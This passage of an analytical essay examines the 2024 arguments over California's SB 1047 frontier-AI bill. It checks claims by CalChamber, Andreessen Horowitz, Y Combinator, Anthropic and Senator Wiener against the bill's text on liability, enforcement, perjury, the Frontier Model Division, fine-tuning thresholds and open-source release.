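| Operators need a "kill switch" for emergencies | They need a shutdown capability, with no mention of emergencies |
| The Frontier Model Division is part of the Department of Technology | It is part of the Government Operations Agency |

CalChamber most likely reused an old summary. Its other complaints, about vague standards and liability for misuse, did not depend on these details.

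Meta and Google also opposed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), published in August, quotes their letters to lawmakers. Meta predicted that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google predicted that it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Both predictions are about the whole bill rather than a specific clause that could be checked against a particular version.

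### Regulating models instead of their uses

Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, said in the firm's June interview *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* that lawmakers should instead regulate "specific high-risk applications and malicious end users." CalChamber had made a similar argument to the Assembly.

This objection applies to every version of the bill. From 20 June the bill defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", and the duties began before that training, whatever the developer planned to do with the model. No amendment could have satisfied Midha without turning it into a different bill.

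Andreessen Horowitz developed the argument in its reply to Wiener's July letter. The reply, a16z (2024), is dated 2 August but concerns the text of 3 July. The firm pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to create bioweapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or to carry out large cyberattacks, and concluded that a second law aimed at the technology would add little. But the attacker commits these crimes, while the bill was about the developer, who might have been able to make the attack harder. The threat of prison may also not deter someone willing to release a pathogen.

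The AI company Anthropic disagreed with the investors about whether developers have that ability. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) argued that when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. But a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help and to resist people who try to take it over for destructive purposes. Anthropic concluded that developers owe the public a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them.

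The comparison is persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but less so for an open-weight model, because users can cheaply remove its refusals.

### Liability for what other people do

In its July entry, CalChamber said that the bill created liability for failing to block "any and all conceivable uses" that might do harm, even if a third party "jailbreaks" the model, or tricks it into ignoring its restrictions. CalChamber was right about third parties, because the developer's safeguards had to address misuse, and jailbreaking is one of the most common kinds. But it overstated the standard, as it had in June, because the bill required only "reasonable safeguards".

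Suppose a user jailbreaks a model to get help with an attack on a power grid. If no researcher had described the jailbreak, and the developer had tested its model against known methods and fixed the weaknesses it found, the developer would have had a good defence. It would not have had a good defence if it had read about the jailbreak a year earlier and done nothing.

In his letter of 1 July, Wiener (2024) argued that the bill added little to the risk developers already faced, because anyone harmed could already sue the developer of any model, large or small, under ordinary tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users limit such claims, and cited a California Supreme Court decision that bars negligence claims for "pure economic loss" in deference to a contract. The decision is of limited help to the firm's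 case, because people killed in a pandemic or a blackout have usually signed no contract with the developer, and their losses are not purely economic.

Industry had no common position on liability that the Legislature could adopt. Anthropic wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe, even one that someone else had partly caused, if their safety protocols fell short of best practice and this materially contributed to it. CalChamber wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm.

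### Enforcement before anyone is hurt

Anthropic objected mainly to the timing of enforcement. It wrote that the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred", because the bill required safety protocols to meet a standard that the state could enforce at any time.

Wiener had described the bill differently three weeks earlier, writing that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Anthropic was right about the text. In the committee's June summary, the Attorney General needed only "reasonable cause to believe that a person is in violation" to sue, and the civil penalty did not depend on harm. Wiener's statement that only the Attorney General could sue was correct on 1 July, but the new text added the Labor Commissioner two days later.

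Anthropic had applied its own safety policy to two product launches and called it "a reasonable burden" for a company able to train a covered model. But it argued that nobody yet knew what a good safety protocol looked like. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, which was less than a year old, yet the first launch exposed many ambiguities in it. A state agency with less experience might require the wrong tests, and companies would then spend their effort on them.

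Its alternative would let companies write their own protocols, require them to publish those protocols and be truthful about them, and hold the companies responsible if a poor protocol led to a catastrophe. The next table compares the two schemes.

| Case | 3 July text | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A company writes a weak protocol and follows it; nobody is harmed | The state can sue | The state cannot sue unless a catastrophe is imminent |
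| A company skips tests that its protocol promised; nobody is harmed | The state can sue | The state can sue |
| A weak protocol contributes to a catastrophe | The state can sue | The weakness counts against the company in deciding liability |

Anthropic thought its approach of relying on liability should appeal even to companies that doubted the risks, since they could decline to guard against them "at their own peril". But others would bear much of the harm. If a company worth $10 billion contributes to a pandemic that costs $200 billion, it can pay at most 5 percent of the damage, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to be careful. The Assembly committee's staff had quoted a similar warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for "concrete harms" would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

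Anthropic's point that the science is immature is still a good reason not to write detailed rules. The July text contained few such rules and largely let developers choose their own tests. The risk was that a court or the Frontier Model Division would fill in the details badly.

### Perjury and the claim about jail

Y Combinator's letter said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", since perjury requires a knowing lie. He was right about both the June and July versions of the bill.

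Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument. It quoted the clause requiring an officer to certify "the nature and magnitude of critical harms" that a model "may reasonably cause or enable", and argued that such judgments are too imprecise to swear to. It said an officer might be prosecuted for leaving out some dire possibility, "regardless of likelihood". The word "reasonably" in the clause makes such a prosecution unlikely, and an honest misjudgment would not be perjury.

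The firm is more convincing when it predicts that lawyers would tell their clients to list every imaginable danger, and that the certificates would then give the state very little information. It cited research on financial reporting which found that, above a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. Anthropic also asked for the references to perjury to be removed, arguing that the bill could achieve its aims without them.

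### A new state agency

Anthropic proposed abolishing the Frontier Model Division. It feared that an office with a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models might harm startups and independent developers as well as large companies, depending on the office's "opinions or political agenda". The proposal would instead have given the Government Operations Agency one power, to raise the threshold for covered models after public comment but not to lower it.

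Some of this fear applied more to the spring text, because since 20 June the bill had required developers only to "consider" the Division's guidance. Anthropic quoted that word, so it had read the current version. It still worried that the guidance did not exist yet, and that a company that considered a recommendation and rejected it might have to justify the decision in court.

Andreessen Horowitz objected to the Division's power to change the thresholds from 2027, and wrote that the bill placed "no requirements or guardrails" on it. But the 20 June text required the new definition to cover the models "that pose the greatest risk of enabling critical harms", and barred the Division from changing the $100 million figure. The firm's objection was stronger for the fine-tuning limit, which had no dollar figure.

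### Startups and fine-tuning

Wiener insisted that the bill did not apply to startups because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed for several reasons, some much stronger than others.

It said that early-stage AI companies "routinely" exceed $100 million in training costs, and cited as evidence that several had raised more than that from investors. The bill's threshold applied to spending on training, not money raised, so a startup that raised $150 million and spent $60 million of it on computing for its largest training run would have had no duties. A few startups did plan training runs above the $100 million threshold, and whether the bill "covered startups" depends partly on whether a company that can spend that much on a single model still counts as a startup.

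The firm also wrote that anyone who modifies a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of covered model derivative had no lower limit. This misreads the definitions. The duties applied to developers, and a company that modified a covered model became a developer only if it fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A startup that connected a covered model to its customer database would have made a derivative without becoming a developer.

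The firm was right that Wiener's $100 million did not apply to fine-tuning. Wiener says so himself in another passage of his letter, where he mentions "massive amounts of compute" used for fine-tuning as a separate way for a model to be covered by the bill. But the firm then counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) as if they met the fine-tuning condition. They had used this much computing for their whole training. None was a fine-tuned version of a covered model, and no covered model yet existed.

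Neither letter explains that cheaper computing affects the two routes in opposite ways. Falling prices make it harder for a new model to reach $100 million, as Mowshowitz had complained, but easier for a fine-tuned model to reach a fixed number of operations. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. If the price halves twice, they cost $7.5 million, which far more startups could afford. The firm was therefore right to warn that technical progress would draw in startups that fine-tune models, but falling prices would not draw in those that train models from scratch.

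As a remedy, Anthropic proposed counting a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For an original that cost $200 million, the threshold would be $20 million. This would protect companies as prices fell, but like the earlier 25 percent rule, it would require the fine-tuner to know what the original had cost.

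The bill posed a risk even to startups that had no duties under it. Andreessen Horowitz noted that if a court ordered a developer to shut down a model, every business that relied on the model could suddenly lose access. The July text allowed such orders and made no provision for the developer's customers.

### Open release and companies that might leave

Y Combinator wrote that the "kill switch" and safety evaluations together could become a "de facto ban" on open-source AI. The objection to the kill switch was out of date by the end of June, because the only derivatives a full shutdown now covered were those "controlled by a developer". The objection to safety evaluations still had some basis for future models with dangerous abilities, but not for covered models in general.

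The letter also claimed that companies outside California would be "free from this burden", encouraging developers to leave. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, as California's privacy law does. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill contained no such rule. The June definition of "developer" does not mention California or doing business there. Courts generally presume that a state's laws do not apply to conduct elsewhere, so Wiener was relying on a connection to California that the drafters had not stated, though they could have settled the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

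The firm also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California, since the burden would be much smaller if out-of-state developers were exempt. A lawyer may still properly make the two arguments as alternatives.

Y Combinator also claimed that a "frontier model" designation could apply to Google's search algorithm. Wiener answered that the bill did not use the term. The term did appear in the name of the Frontier Model Division, but companies' duties depended on the definition of "covered model", and ordinary software does not come near the 10^26 training operations in that definition.

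### Anthropic's narrower requests

Several of the smaller requests in Anthropic's letter concerned wording added in June or July. Anthropic asked the Legislature to remove contractors and subcontractors from the whistleblower rules, which the 3 July text had extended to them. It thought the term could include anyone from data labellers to food vendors, and might burden thousands of firms with no connection to catastrophic risk. Removing all contractors would also have taken the new protection away from employees of outside testing firms. The Legislature could instead have limited the extension to contractors who test or secure models.

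Anthropic also described a different catch-22 from the one CalChamber had raised. Developers had to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm before making it available. If giving outside testers access to the model counted as making it available, a developer would have had to finish the assessment before the testers could contribute to it.

Other requests would have relaxed deadlines and penalties:

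- developers would have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident;
- courts would order a company to lock away a few secure copies of a model's weights instead of deleting them all;
- the bill would drop its rules on uniform prices and on identifying cloud customers.

Anthropic promised to support the bill only if the Legislature made all the changes the company had proposed. It said it "may or may not" support a version with only some of them.

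### What the supporters said, and what they had not obtained

Computer scientists disagreed about the bill. In his letter, Wiener named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as endorsers. Critics included Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks.

In July, Wiener based his case for the bill on promises the large laboratories had already made to the White House to test their models for dangerous abilities. A law requiring those tests would change little for a company that kept its word, but he wanted one because voluntary commitments "may shift and change" with new leadership or competition. Anthropic opposed the bill as written but agreed with his underlying point, writing that the private sector did not have "adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic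 risks on its own. Opponents who called the duties crushing had to explain why the companies had volunteered for so many of them. Anthropic gave the best answer, that mistakes are harder to correct in a legal standard than in a company's own policy.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors, defended the bill to the Assembly committee as both a protection against catastrophe and a way of "leveling the playing field for academics and startups." The second claim depended mostly on CalCompute, which the Legislature had still not funded.

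Some supporters had wanted a stricter bill. The July text did not address Mowshowitz's objection to the $100 million condition, and it kept the $500 million damage figure that the Future of Life Institute had wanted the Legislature to drop. Anthropic's amendments would have removed most enforcement before a catastrophe, moving the bill further from what these supporters wanted. Wiener wrote on 1 July that he was still waiting for detailed proposals from Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic, which the bill would probably have covered, gave him a detailed proposal of seven pages.
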